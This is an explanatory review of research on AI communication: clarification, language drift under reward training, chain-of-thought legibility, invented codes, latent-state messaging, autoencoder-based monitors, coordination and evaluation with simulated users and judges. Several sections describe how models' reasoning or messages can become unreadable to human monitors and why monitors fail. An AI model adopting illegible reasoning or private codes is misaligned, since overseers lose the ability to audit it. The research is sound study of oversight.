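These calculations use the assistant's own estimates, so an overconfident assistant will ask too little. In the rounds where GPT-5 mini asked for clarification, it had given the same answer 96% of the time in the first run but had been right only 71% of the time. Suppose an assistant treated that 96% as its chance of being right, with the email example's rewards of 1 and −1. It would value acting now at 0.92 and a perfect answer to its question at only 0.08 more. With the true 71%, those values are 0.42 and 0.58. If asking reduced the reward by 0.2, the assistant would act when it should ask.

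It may also be wrong about how people reply. REVOIR simulates people who know what they want and say so. To see what happens when they don't, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had the users in their test dismiss a fifth of the clarification attempts with remarks like "Just go with your best guess". REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers when the first answer was final. The ordinary agents got clearly worse as users became less attentive, but REVOIR did not.

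A more serious problem arises when the person has a goal that the assistant hasn't considered. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier probability of each goal by how likely the new evidence would be if the person had that goal, so a goal that starts at zero stays there, however clearly the person signals it. If there is a third Tom, an assistant that considers only two may take even a puzzled reply as evidence for one of them. REVOIR reduces this risk by letting the model propose new meanings as the conversation continues.

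People can also misunderstand what an assistant can do. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (November 2026) studies users who ask for the wrong thing as a result. Someone might tell a delivery robot to take the long way round because they think it can't climb stairs, when all they want is the parcel. Reading the instruction more carefully won't reveal this, so the assistant has to notice that the request makes sense only if the person believes something false, and then ask about their goal. In some of the settings tested, but not all, asking questions made language models substantially better at identifying the true goal.

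Finally, an assistant that relies on corrections assumes that people will notice its mistakes. To check their simulated user, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people read logged conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. People and simulator agreed in 72 of 89 cases. But people accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulator rejected, and six of those ten conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. An assistant can make such mistakes easier to spot by stating its interpretation in the answer. Someone who had the 1994 remake in mind can see from "Edmund Gwenn, in the 1947 film" that they need to ask again, but not from the name alone.

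## How training for success can move language away from human use

Many training methods reward a system for results, such as a listener choosing the right picture or a program confirming the right answer. The reward is the same whatever words led to the result. If a speaker says "lamp" whenever it means the sofa, and its partner has learned to choose the sofa in response, both receive the full reward. Agents that start with no language can therefore invent codes unlike human language, and a model that starts with human language can undergo language drift.

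Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, observed this drift in small networks that already knew some English. The speaker had learned to write captions for cartoon scenes, such as "Jenny is scared of the bear". It then played a reference game, in which it described one of two scenes so that a listener could pick it out. Training on the reward for success changed the same weights that stored the speaker's English, so it began to forget the language, and the meanings of its words shifted. Ordinary English was enough to play the game well. When a person picked the most distinctive of the existing human captions, another person found the right scene 97% of the time, even when the two scenes were similar.

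A year earlier, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured how much a pair of networks' English could deteriorate. One network translated French captions into English, and a second translated that English into German. After both had learned to translate, they trained together with a reward that depended only on how well the German matched a human translation. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

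| Training | English in the middle | German at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the German translator learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn from the German result | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| The English must also be plausible | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| The English must be plausible and fit a picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Training both networks on the German result raised the final score by eight points but cut the English score by more than half. Training only the German translator, with the English held fixed, produced about three quarters of that gain, so most of the improvement didn't require lowering the English score.

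For the last two rows, a separate language model checked whether the English was plausible. With only this check, the first network could in principle express "2 elephants and 1 lion" as "democracy is a political system", which is good English with the wrong meaning. The researchers added the picture to prevent that.

Overall statistics can hide such a shift in meaning. In *NeLLCom-Lex*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2025) taught small networks the names that people had used to pick out one of three colours, then had a speaker and a listener train each other to communicate successfully. They measured drift as the distance between the average colour that agents called, say, "pink" and the average colour that people called by that name. Among agents that saw all three colours throughout, the average distance rose from 20 to 47, on a scale where black and white are 100 apart.

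After the agents trained for success, their vocabulary grew from 13 names to 35, closer to the 49 that people used. Judged by vocabulary size alone, they would have wrongly seemed more human. For example, people called one colour "mauve" when the other two colours were similar. Two agents called it "brown" before the training, and "teal" and "concrete" afterwards.

### When only the answer counts

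Today's reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer and ignores the working. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, October 2026) analyses how this can change a model's language. It gives the style of Anthropic's Claude models as a mild example. A tool for translating that style into plain English turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge".

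They define drift as the average divergence between what people would write and what the model would write:

LD(π) = Eₓ [ Σ P(z, y | x) · ln( P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ) ]

Here x is a problem, z is the working and y is the answer. P is the probability that people would write that working and answer, π is the probability that the model would, and Eₓ is the average over problems. Drift is zero when P and π match, and grows without limit as π approaches zero for any working and answer that people would write.

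Suppose people explain a sum in plain words 90% of the time and in an odd shorthand 10% of the time, and both always lead to the right answer. A model that uses each half of the time has a drift of

0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37

A model that uses plain words only 1% of the time has a drift of about 3.8. Both models earn the full reward, as does one that matches people exactly.

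Sullivan and Koller's first theorem shows that, for any task and starting model, training on answers alone can lead to any amount of drift without ever lowering the expected reward. To prove this, they mix the starting model with an extreme one that always gives the best answer but first writes the working that people would be least likely to write. As the extreme model's share grows, the expected reward never falls, and drift increases without limit.

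The second theorem concerns supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict the working as well as the answer. If the training examples use plain words 90% of the time, a model that rarely uses them will predict the examples badly. Its average error rises from about 0.33 to 4.15 as its use of plain words falls from 90% to 1%. So if training never increases the error, drift can't exceed a finite limit. That limit depends on the starting model and the examples, and could be high if the examples don't closely resemble human writing.

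These theorems describe what each kind of training allows, but don't show what a typical run will do. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular supervised run could drift further than a particular reinforcement learning run. They also cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. They hypothesize that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour to solve a task. If the model can already solve the task and only needs to become more reliable, they expect little drift.

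### Testing the idea on school mathematics

To test this, they trained small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. They trained each model with both methods, using five random seeds per method, for 30 runs in all. Nobody can calculate how likely people are to write every possible solution, so the researchers measured how easy the working was to follow. They cut the working off at ten points, from the very beginning to 90% of the way through, and had three other small models guess the final answer from it without giving them the problem. A guess counted as correct if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

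| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First or last answer right before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Right after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Right after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Difference in legibility to other models | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Difference in legibility to sister runs | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |

The last two rows summarise the difference across all the cut-off points. A negative number means that the working was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Llama and Gemma, which had to learn most of the skill, had negative numbers, even when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, but it often went on to invent new ones until it ran out of space. About two thirds of its gain came from learning to stop after its answer, and its working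 stayed as legible as the supervised version's.

In one problem, Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25. After reinforcement learning, Llama wrote "2 - 25 = 23" and gave the correct answer, 23. The reward could not penalise the faulty equation. The working still affected what the models answered. When the researchers replaced it with working from another problem, the models became less likely to give their original answers.

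The experiment supports the hypothesis, but only weakly. Its readers were small models, so it doesn't show whether people would have the same trouble. The score also depends on how early the working reaches the result, because a reader can't easily guess the answer if the decisive sum comes last, even when the solution is clear. The contrast between new and existing skills relies on Qwen alone, which differs from the other two models in more than its initial accuracy.

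The sister runs were models trained from the same base in the same way, but with different random seeds. For Llama and Gemma, they had more trouble following each other's working after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction, much as separate populations of agents can settle on different names. The supervised runs had an advantage because they had all imitated the same written solutions. Still, developers can't assume that one model will understand another's working just because both trained on the same problems.

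### Does limiting drift limit success?

Sullivan and Koller's third theorem would have the most serious consequences in practice. It states that for any limit on drift, some model beyond the limit earns a higher expected reward than every model within it. They infer that developers will have to accept more and more drift to keep improving their models in this way.

The theorem holds, but it applies equally to a model that reasons in perfect English, because the measure counts changes in the answers as well as in the working. Suppose people get a problem right 90% of the time, and a model's working matches theirs exactly. Only its answers differ:

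| Model's answers right | Drift |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 |
| 100% | infinite |

The perfect model has infinite drift because it never gives the wrong answers that people sometimes give. The theorem matters less than it may seem to, because the table shows that a drift limit of 0.37 would lower this model's accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. The theorem doesn't establish how steep the trade-off is for real models, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge.

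They still count a change in the answers alone as language drift. If most people get a problem wrong, and a model writes their usual working followed by the right answer, the working no longer means what it did. That is a fair description of such a model, but another model could write correct working that few people would have thought of, in English anyone could read. The measure would count this as drift too, so the theorem doesn't show that readable working lowers accuracy.

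The experimental evidence is mixed. Sullivan and Koller had not yet tested the third theorem themselves, but they note that penalizing DeepSeek's R1 models for mixing languages made the reasoning more readable and lowered performance. They also cite a 2025 finding that removing illegible passages from the reasoning of advanced models made the results considerably worse.

In the translation game, by contrast, the constraints improved both the English and the German. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, also reduced drift and improved task completion. They trained a copy of the model for success, trained the original to imitate samples of the copy's output, and repeated the cycle.

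These results don't contradict the theorem, which compares the best possible models under each limit. Training rarely produces the best possible model, and a constraint can lead to a better one by ruling out bad solutions. Requiring readable language may therefore leave performance intact in one task and reduce it considerably in another, so developers have to measure the effect in each case.

### Compact codes from pretrained models

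Models can also depart from ordinary language without further training. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (January 2026), Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues had models such as GPT-4o describe one of ten images to a listener. When they limited GPT-4o to a single word, it sometimes made one up without being asked, such as "Surfdog". When they told it to devise a concise language first, it wrote a small dictionary, usually with about one entry per image. Some entries built on others. For example, a "zorp" was a matte cylinder, a "plok" was a small cube, and a "snarp" was a zorp close to a plok.

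GPT-4o listeners that knew about the code identified flags 89% of the time from descriptions of about ten characters, compared with 79% for ordinary language. The code also did better for everyday photographs. When listeners mistook the code for ordinary language, their accuracy fell by about 10 to 15 percentage points on flags and 30 to 40 on scenes of geometric objects.

People who didn't know the code had trouble too. Fifteen participants found the right flag 85% of the time when given five ordinary words, but 43% when given one code word. Some of this gap must come from having one word instead of five. GPT-4o hadn't seen the dictionary either, but it found the right flag 71% of the time from the same code word. Carmeli and colleagues also found that models can devise codes that outsiders find hard to read.

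The reported savings leave out the effort of learning the dictionary. A listener has to receive it or work it out before "snarp" can save anyone time. A dictionary for ten images is also useful only if those images keep coming up. Two agents that exchange thousands of messages about the same items could save enough time to make up for that effort, but a person who asks an assistant one question would not.

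### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to keep human language in the training. Lazaridou and colleagues tried adding the two objectives together:

total loss = loss on the game + λ · loss on human captions

A larger λ keeps the speaker closer to human captions. But both objectives adjust the same weights, so the developer still has to trade success against the quality of the language.

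In another method, they avoided this conflict by freezing the captioning model after it had learned English. For each target, the frozen model produced 20 captions, and a separate component learned which one would best help the listener. This speaker communicated with people better than the alternatives. However, it could only choose from the frozen model's captions, so if none of the 20 distinguished the two scenes, training for success could not supply a better one.

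Agents that learn a task from scratch can learn a human-designed language at the same time. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) trained simulated agents to hunt prey, gather resources and find landmarks while learning to describe what they saw. These agents did better on all five tasks than agents that invented their own codes, and they coped better with unfamiliar partners. Even agents that learned to describe what they saw but couldn't send messages outperformed agents with neither ability. When the researchers inserted a message announcing prey to the north, the agents became more likely to go north.

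However, a program, not people, generated the descriptions from rules in a tiny language of terms such as "North" and "Center". A designer has to write such rules for every task and decide in advance what is worth mentioning, so the agents can't report a danger that the designer didn't think to name.

A penalty on messages can discourage long-winded language, but it doesn't by itself keep the language human. Vaduguru and colleagues trained their speaker for success and brevity, measuring brevity by word count, which favours "snarp" over "cylinder by a cube". Their training still favoured intelligible messages because the listener already knew English and did not change while the speaker trained. People played only with the finished speaker. Developers could instead base the penalty on people's response times during training, which would measure the effort directly, but people would have to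 play a very large number of games.

Another approach restricts which words the models can rely on, without changing the models themselves. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a way to certify terms that two agents use alike. Both agents see the same examples and judge whether a term such as "spam" applies, doesn't apply or is unclear. A public record stores their verdicts. The protocol calculates an upper bound on how often the agents contradict each other, and certifies the term if the bound is below a chosen threshold and the agents gave enough definite verdicts. For decisions that matter, the agents use only certified terms.

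If the agents never contradict each other in k comparisons, the upper bound on their contradiction rate at 95% confidence is about 2.7 / (k + 2.7). Meeting a 5% threshold therefore requires at least 52 comparisons without a contradiction. One contradiction in 60 comparisons raises the bound to about 7%, so the term fails.

The researchers tried this on two versions of a small Qwen model that they had trained to moderate content by different standards. Of six terms, only "benign" and "sensitive" passed. Restricting the agents to these two reduced disagreement from 5.3% to 2.6%, but it also removed "harmful" and "escalate", which are nearly essential for moderation.

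In a simulation with colour words, the protocol reduced disagreement by as much as 96%. That figure comes from agents whose word meanings differed randomly. In 95 of 100 such runs, the protocol correctly detected that the agents had no reliable common vocabulary and certified no words, which left them unable to communicate. When meanings differed moderately, the protocol certified about 2.6 of the six words on average, and disagreement fell from 7.4% to 2.1%.

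Certificates also go out of date. When the researchers changed what a word meant to one agent after certification, disagreement on the certified words rose from 2.2% to 4.6%, until a new test removed the word. The protocol assumes that agents answer honestly during the test. Agents can also agree on a meaning that people don't share, so someone would have to compare the agents' verdicts with people's.

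### Agents that exchange internal states

All these remedies assume that agents communicate in words. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, reviews 18 works, available by July 2026, in which language models pass some of their internal numbers directly to each other instead. Suppose an agent is 60% inclined to say "left" and 40% inclined to say "right". In text it has to choose one. With CIPHER, one of the methods in the review, it can send the mixture

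0.6 · e(left) + 0.4 · e(right)

where e(w) is the list of numbers that represents the word w inside the model. The partner receives the agent's uncertainty along with its preference. Other methods send the results of later processing steps, or the stored calculations that a model uses to avoid rereading a text. This can save time because one agent doesn't have to write a message and the other doesn't have to read it.

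Liu estimates that one token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, while a single internal state can hold more than 40,000. But much of that raw capacity may be of no use to the receiving model, and a text message contains many tokens. Sending internal states also requires access to the internals of both models, and usually similar models or extra training to match their representations.

People can't read such messages without special tools, so Liu recommends text wherever someone needs to check the exchange, and internal states for intermediate steps between closely linked agents. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) similarly argue that language belongs at a model's boundary and not in its internal processing, and they accept that this makes the model harder to audit. If developers follow this advice, users will see ordinary language in the final answer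 even when the agents that produced it exchanged no words. A readable answer will then be no evidence that anyone could have followed how the agents reached it.

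## Measuring communicative competence, and why success can mislead

The obvious measure of communicative competence is how often partners succeed at a task, but it doesn't show what their messages would mean to anyone outside the pair. If a listener picks the right picture 95% of the time, the speaker's messages must contain information that listener can use.

A short proof makes this precise. Let S(x) be the message a speaker sends for target x, and L(m) the listener's choice after message m. A relabelling σ replaces every message with another and never turns two different messages into the same one, so a reverse relabelling σ⁻¹ can undo it. If the speaker relabels every message and the listener undoes the relabelling before choosing, the listener's choice is

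L(σ⁻¹(σ(S(x)))) = L(S(x))

The listener makes the same choice as before for every target, so any score based on its choices stays the same. But an outsider who gives the words their ordinary meanings now reads σ(S(x)) instead of S(x). If σ swaps "lamp" and "sofa", the pair still succeeds every time, but the outsider misreads both words. A vocabulary of ten words has 3,628,800 relabellings, including the one that changes nothing, and they all get the same score.

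The proof doesn't predict that training will produce a relabelled code. That risk arises when both partners can change together. Vaduguru and colleagues trained a speaker with a fixed listener, so the two couldn't change together.

### Explanations that fit the conversation but miss the details

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) applies the argument to texts that describe a model's internal states. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models. The first writes a short English explanation of a list of numbers taken from inside a language model. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the explanation, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The hope is that people can monitor a model by reading the explanations.

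The second model could undo any relabelling by the first, so accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the explanations mean what they seem to mean. Denamganaï cites a pair of models that other researchers had started off with implausible explanations. Its reconstructions accounted for 68% of the variation in the numbers, compared with 70% for an ordinary pair, but only 0.7% of its claims seemed plausible, against 7.6% for the ordinary pair.

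Denamganaï then tested whether the explanations help a reader tell true statements from false ones. The test used about 95 conversations for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account, such as "the user asks about trademark compliance", and up to eight false accounts that changed one or two details, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright". Another language model, acting as the judge, read only the explanation and chose the account that fitted it.

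A judge can sometimes guess the true account from the wording of the options. To allow for this, Denamganaï also gave the judge an explanation from a different conversation and used the resulting score as a floor:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

With Qwen's explanations, the score was 0.615 and the floor 0.563, so the gain was 12%. With Gemma's, the gain was about 25%. A judge that read the conversation itself gained between 92% and 100%, partly because an earlier filter had removed false accounts that a reader of the conversation might accept. The explanations were much more useful when the false accounts described entirely different conversations. In that case, most of the methods that used Qwen's explanations or the underlying numbers gained between 58% and 74%.

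Neither pair's explanations separated true accounts from close false ones, and a private code doesn't explain this failure. A reconstruction model from the Gemma pair, which had never trained with Qwen's explanations, read them as well as Qwen's own did. Gemma's pair did share some conventions that an outsider missed, but both pairs' explanations were mostly ordinary English that lacked the necessary details. Training had never required the explanations to rule out a similar but false account. A reference game has the same weakness if its candidates are too easy to tell apart.

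A monitor would be most useful for facts that the conversation can't settle. In a second experiment, Denamganaï gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then asked again without the hint to see whether it had caused the answer. A simple statistical probe could detect the hint's influence in the models' internal numbers. The models' explanations never mentioned the hint, and nothing that read them gained more than 8%.

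### Opposite codes that always succeed

Even the two partners may not share a code. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) simulates agents that take turns as speaker and listener. The speaker sees a red or a green light and sends a signal, and the listener opens or closes a switch. Each light has one correct action, but the agents don't know which. The speaker never sees what the listener does and the listener never sees the light, so the signal and the reward are all they both see. This extreme case is meant to represent partners who perceive the world very differently, as people and machines may.

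Suppose red requires closing the switch and green requires opening it. Agents A and B could settle on this arrangement:

| Speaker | Light | Signal | Listener's action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | "bim" | B closes | success |
| A | green | "dax" | B opens | success |
| B | red | "dax" | A closes | success |
| B | green | "bim" | A opens | success |

The agents succeed every time, but "bim" means red when A says it and green when B says it. The pairs in *From Grunts to Grammar* also used a different code in each direction. Here, the agents can't notice the contradiction because they don't know which action belongs to which light. If A assumes that B responds to "bim" as A would, it will wrongly conclude from its rewards that red requires opening the switch.

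To detect such cases, Kondylidis and colleagues measured how often the listener met the speaker's intent by doing what the speaker would have done on hearing the signal. They ran each experiment 1,000 times, letting the agents settle on a code and then changing who could talk to whom. The highest possible reward is 1.

| First phase | Reward | Intent met | Second phase | Reward | Intent met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
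| Two agents | 1.00 | 49% | A third agent joins | 0.80 | 70% |
| Three agents, all pairs talk | 0.99 | 98% | A fourth agent joins | 0.99 | 99% |
| Three agents, one pair never talks | 0.99 | 50% | All pairs talk | 0.71 | 69% |

In about 40% of runs the speaker's intent was almost always met, and in another 40% it almost never was, so the 49% doesn't describe a typical pair. Pairs could include a newcomer if they shared a code, but not if they had opposite codes.

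A third agent prevents the problem if all three talk to each other, because it has to understand both of the others. If A uses "bim" for red and B uses it for green, no single response to "bim" will suit both. Three agents weren't enough when one pair never talked. If B and C talk only to A, they can share one code for speaking and the opposite one for listening. To detect misunderstandings in larger populations, Kondylidis and colleagues suggest that these could include a team of three agents that all talk to each other.

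This safeguard works because each agent responds to a signal the same way whoever sends it, but a language model that knows its partner's name could keep a separate code for each partner. The misunderstandings may also be less permanent than the experiment suggests, because the original agents had stopped trying random signals and actions before the newcomer arrived.

### Similar objects, similar messages

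Researchers also examine the structure of an invented code. The most common measure is topographic similarity, the degree to which similar objects get similar messages. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) uses a simple version. For every pair of objects, it counts the features in which they differ and the single-letter edits needed to turn one object's message into the other's. Topographic similarity is the rank correlation between these two lists of distances.

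Here are three codes for four objects:

| Object | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | ka | ka | ka |
| Red square | ko | ko | mo |
| Blue circle | ma | am | ma |
| Blue square | mo | mo | ko |
| Topographic similarity | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In code 1, two messages differ in as many letters as their objects differ in features. Code 3 uses the same four messages but swaps two of them, so the first letter no longer corresponds to colour, though the second still corresponds to shape. All three codes allow perfect success, because every object has its own message.

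Code 2 reverses the letters of one message in code 1. A listener who knew that the order didn't matter would understand it just as well, yet the score falls by half. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) criticises the measure on these grounds, since free word order and synonyms can lower the score of a language that does build its messages from reusable parts. A high score can also mislead. If "k" meant blue and "m" meant red, code 1 would still score 1, so the measure can't detect a consistent relabelling.

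Invented codes usually score lower than human languages. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) found only one invented code that scored within the range of the natural languages it tested, at 0.507. Whether a higher score makes a code more useful seems to depend on the task. *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication* (2023) cites a correlation of 0.83 between topographic similarity and success with new objects. But *Emergent Communication* (2022) found that in games with photographs, improvements in handling new images didn't come with higher topographic similarity. *Concept-Best-Matching* (2024) adds that the measure doesn't match an agent's symbols to human concepts, which a person would need in order to understand the symbols.

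### Whether a message changes anything

A message can be informative and still have no effect on the listener. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish between positive signalling, in which a message depends on what the speaker sees or does, and positive listening, in which a message changes the listener's behaviour. They trained agents on simple games in which the agents received payoffs and could send each other messages. Some agents' messages reliably indicated what the sender would do next but did not change what the partner did. These messages were a by-product of how the networks had learned the task.

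To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues proposed intervening on the message. In each situation, the experimenter tries every message m the speaker could have sent and records how likely the listener would be to take each action a. The causal influence of communication is the average over situations of

Σ p(a, m) · log₂[ p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m)) ]

The result is one bit if two equally likely messages each lead to a different action, and zero if the listener ignores the messages. The comparison has to be made within each situation. Suppose a speaker truthfully announces its next move and the listener always picks the best reply, which varies with the payoffs. Averaged over many games, each announcement is followed by each reply equally often, so the listener appears to ignore the speaker.

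Lowe and colleagues consider success an adequate measure of how well partners communicate in an ordinary reference game, because the agents only send messages and respond to them. When agents can also act on the world, they may succeed more often just because they have learned to act better. A drop in success when the message channel is removed doesn't prove that they were communicating either. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) explains that the channel gives the networks extra capacity, which may have helped them learn even if they never used it to communicate.

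*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, November 2026) tested listening in current models. Two agents each had half of an arithmetic problem and could save notes in a store. Nobody had told them that they shared the store or that other agents existed. The researchers ran two independently built versions of the experiment, and both agents found the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one and 47 of 50 in the other. When the researchers changed only the store, giving each agent a private one, they never did. The agents therefore needed each other's notes to succeed.

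One run also shows a limit of measuring influence. An agent working on an unrelated problem had saved its answer, 52, under a name that another agent then used for the number 77. When the first agent looked up its answer and found 77, it noted that this was incorrect and submitted 52. A measure of influence on the final action would count this as not listening, although the agent had read the message and rightly rejected it. In *Humanlike Emergent Language in Multi-Agent Systems*, Peters (2025) argues that existing measures of listening capture how well agents follow orders, but not their ability to assess or reject a message.

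### Partners who have never met

An agent that communicates well only with its training partner, or with copies of itself, may have learned a private convention. Researchers therefore compare self-play, in which an agent plays with itself, with cross-play, in which it plays with an independently developed partner. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using nine small games.

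Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal for free by leaving a light on or off, or pay 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also stop the game for a small reward. If p is the probability that they interpret the light in the same way, signalling and guessing earns on average

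10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Removing the wall guarantees 5 points, so signalling is better only if p is above 75%. For strangers who have agreed on nothing, p should be about 50%.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for the cat, so it coordinated well with itself. In one game with GPT-5.2, Gemini used this convention despite recognising that it was arbitrary, but GPT-5.2 treated "light on" for the dog as the natural convention. Overall, pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed.

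Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs that specified how both players should act. These programs did well when one program controlled both players, but much worse when two separately written programs were paired, even if the same model had written both. Many relied on alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" in English but "Hund" (dog) before "Katze" (cat) in German.

Sharing a model doesn't guarantee success, however. When GPT-5.2 learned that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in only about 5% of games, down from about 75%. In the other games, it turned on the light regardless of the animal. A more capable model wasn't reliably better either. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 chose the safe option more reliably than Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters.

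When the researchers added a principle to every agent's instructions not to rely on arbitrary conventions, the agents consistently removed the wall. This improved their scores by making the signal unnecessary. In games where partners could have formed a convention as they played, the same principle made the agents too cautious. Most real conversations allow partners to adapt and correct each other, so failure at a first meeting doesn't show that two models would keep misunderstanding each other.

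### Fixed questions and live conversations

Many tests of communicative skill involve no partner. Ma and colleagues report that researchers commonly test pragmatic ability with multiple-choice questions, and that most of the datasets they reviewed build on existing ones, partly because recruiting people is hard. Fixed questions are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but whoever wrote them has already decided when the model should speak and what it needs to know.

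*ChatBench* (2025) compared models that answered questions alone with people who used the same models. GPT-4o alone scored 25 percentage points higher than a small Llama model, but the gap was only 5 points in one of the conditions where people worked with the models. A developer who relied on the model-only test would have greatly overestimated how much more GPT-4o helped people in that condition than the Llama model did.

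*InteractiveWorld* (2026) compared live and fixed versions of the same 120 tasks, in which an assistant helps someone plan, find things or avoid accidents. The fixed versions presented the same scenes as a sequence of images followed by a question. All eight models scored higher on the fixed versions. In one type of task, the question in the fixed version is whether the assistant should interrupt, which reveals that an interruption may be needed. Models also solved many tasks only in the live version, so subtracting a constant from the fixed score wouldn't correct the error.

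A test that stops after one request can also miss failures that appear later in a conversation. *ToolTurns* (November 2026), a benchmark of agents that use software tools, follows each initial request with two more that depend on the conversation so far. Every agent did worse on both follow-ups than on the initial request, and none completed as many as two in five of the full conversations.

### Simulated users

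When researchers test an agent in live conversation, they often use another language model to play the user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer service tasks. The same agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users.

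The simulated users made the agent's job easier. Real customers tended to begin with something like "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", while a simulated one might give a full name, an email address, an order number and a date at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and only 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. If a customer supplies every detail at the start, the agent has nothing to ask, so the test can't measure whether the agent knows when to ask.

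Better models weren't reliably more realistic. On an index of similarity to people, the best simulated user scored 76 out of 100, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. In a small trial, telling simulated users to behave more like the real customers made some of their habits more realistic but lowered the overall score from 70.9 to 64.6. The human participants were playing roles too, so people with real orders to return might differ even more from the simulations.

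The errors vary by task and user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for the retail tasks. They found that simulated users made agents look too weak on hard tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones. Switching to a different simulated user could change an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A developer who tested only with simulated users could therefore overlook the people an agent serves worst.

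This uncertainty also affects experiments that used simulated users to study asking for clarification, such as those by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues. Deng and colleagues simulated a customer who didn't volunteer information, but even this customer answered more dependably than many people would.

### Model judges

Models often score the conversations as well. Several teams have used Cohen's kappa to measure how closely these model judges agree with people, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) gave its judges specific written criteria for each response. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents that talk with a user, asked for ratings of whole conversations, and *ToolTurns* used both approaches.

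| What the judge assessed | Agreement with people | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Specific written criteria | 0.87 | *Audio MultiChallenge* |
| Naturalness | 0.70 | *Dialogue SWE-Bench* |
| Whether the task succeeded | 0.68 | *ToolTurns* |
| Five aspects of dialogue quality | 0.53 | *ToolTurns* |
| Coherence of the whole dialogue | 0.51 | *Dialogue SWE-Bench* |

Judges seem to do best when the question is narrow, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because the scales differ. They have more trouble with intentions, which a test of communicative competence has to cover. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), the ratings of the best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated with people's ratings at only 0.34 for intentionality, compared with more than 0.5 for whether a reply contained the right information. That check used just 50 examples.

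A judge with moderate agreement can still be useful for comparing systems, because some of its errors cancel out over many conversations. The *Dialogue SWE-Bench* judge ranked 84.3% of pairs of systems correctly for coherence, counting only pairs that people had rated clearly differently. Systematic errors don't cancel out, and *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) lists known biases towards answers in a certain position, longer answers and the judge's own writing. Denamganaï encountered position bias in a small Qwen model used to filter the test accounts. The model picked the same one of two true accounts in both orders only 28% of the time. The remedy was to accept a verdict only if it stayed the same when the order changed.

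Judges can also overrate one quality and underrate another. In the customer service experiment, GPT-5.1 rated the agent much more human-like than people did, but was slightly less likely to consider the task a success. A highly rated conversation may still have failed at its task. In *ToolTurns*, the correlation between quality ratings and completed tasks was only 0.23.

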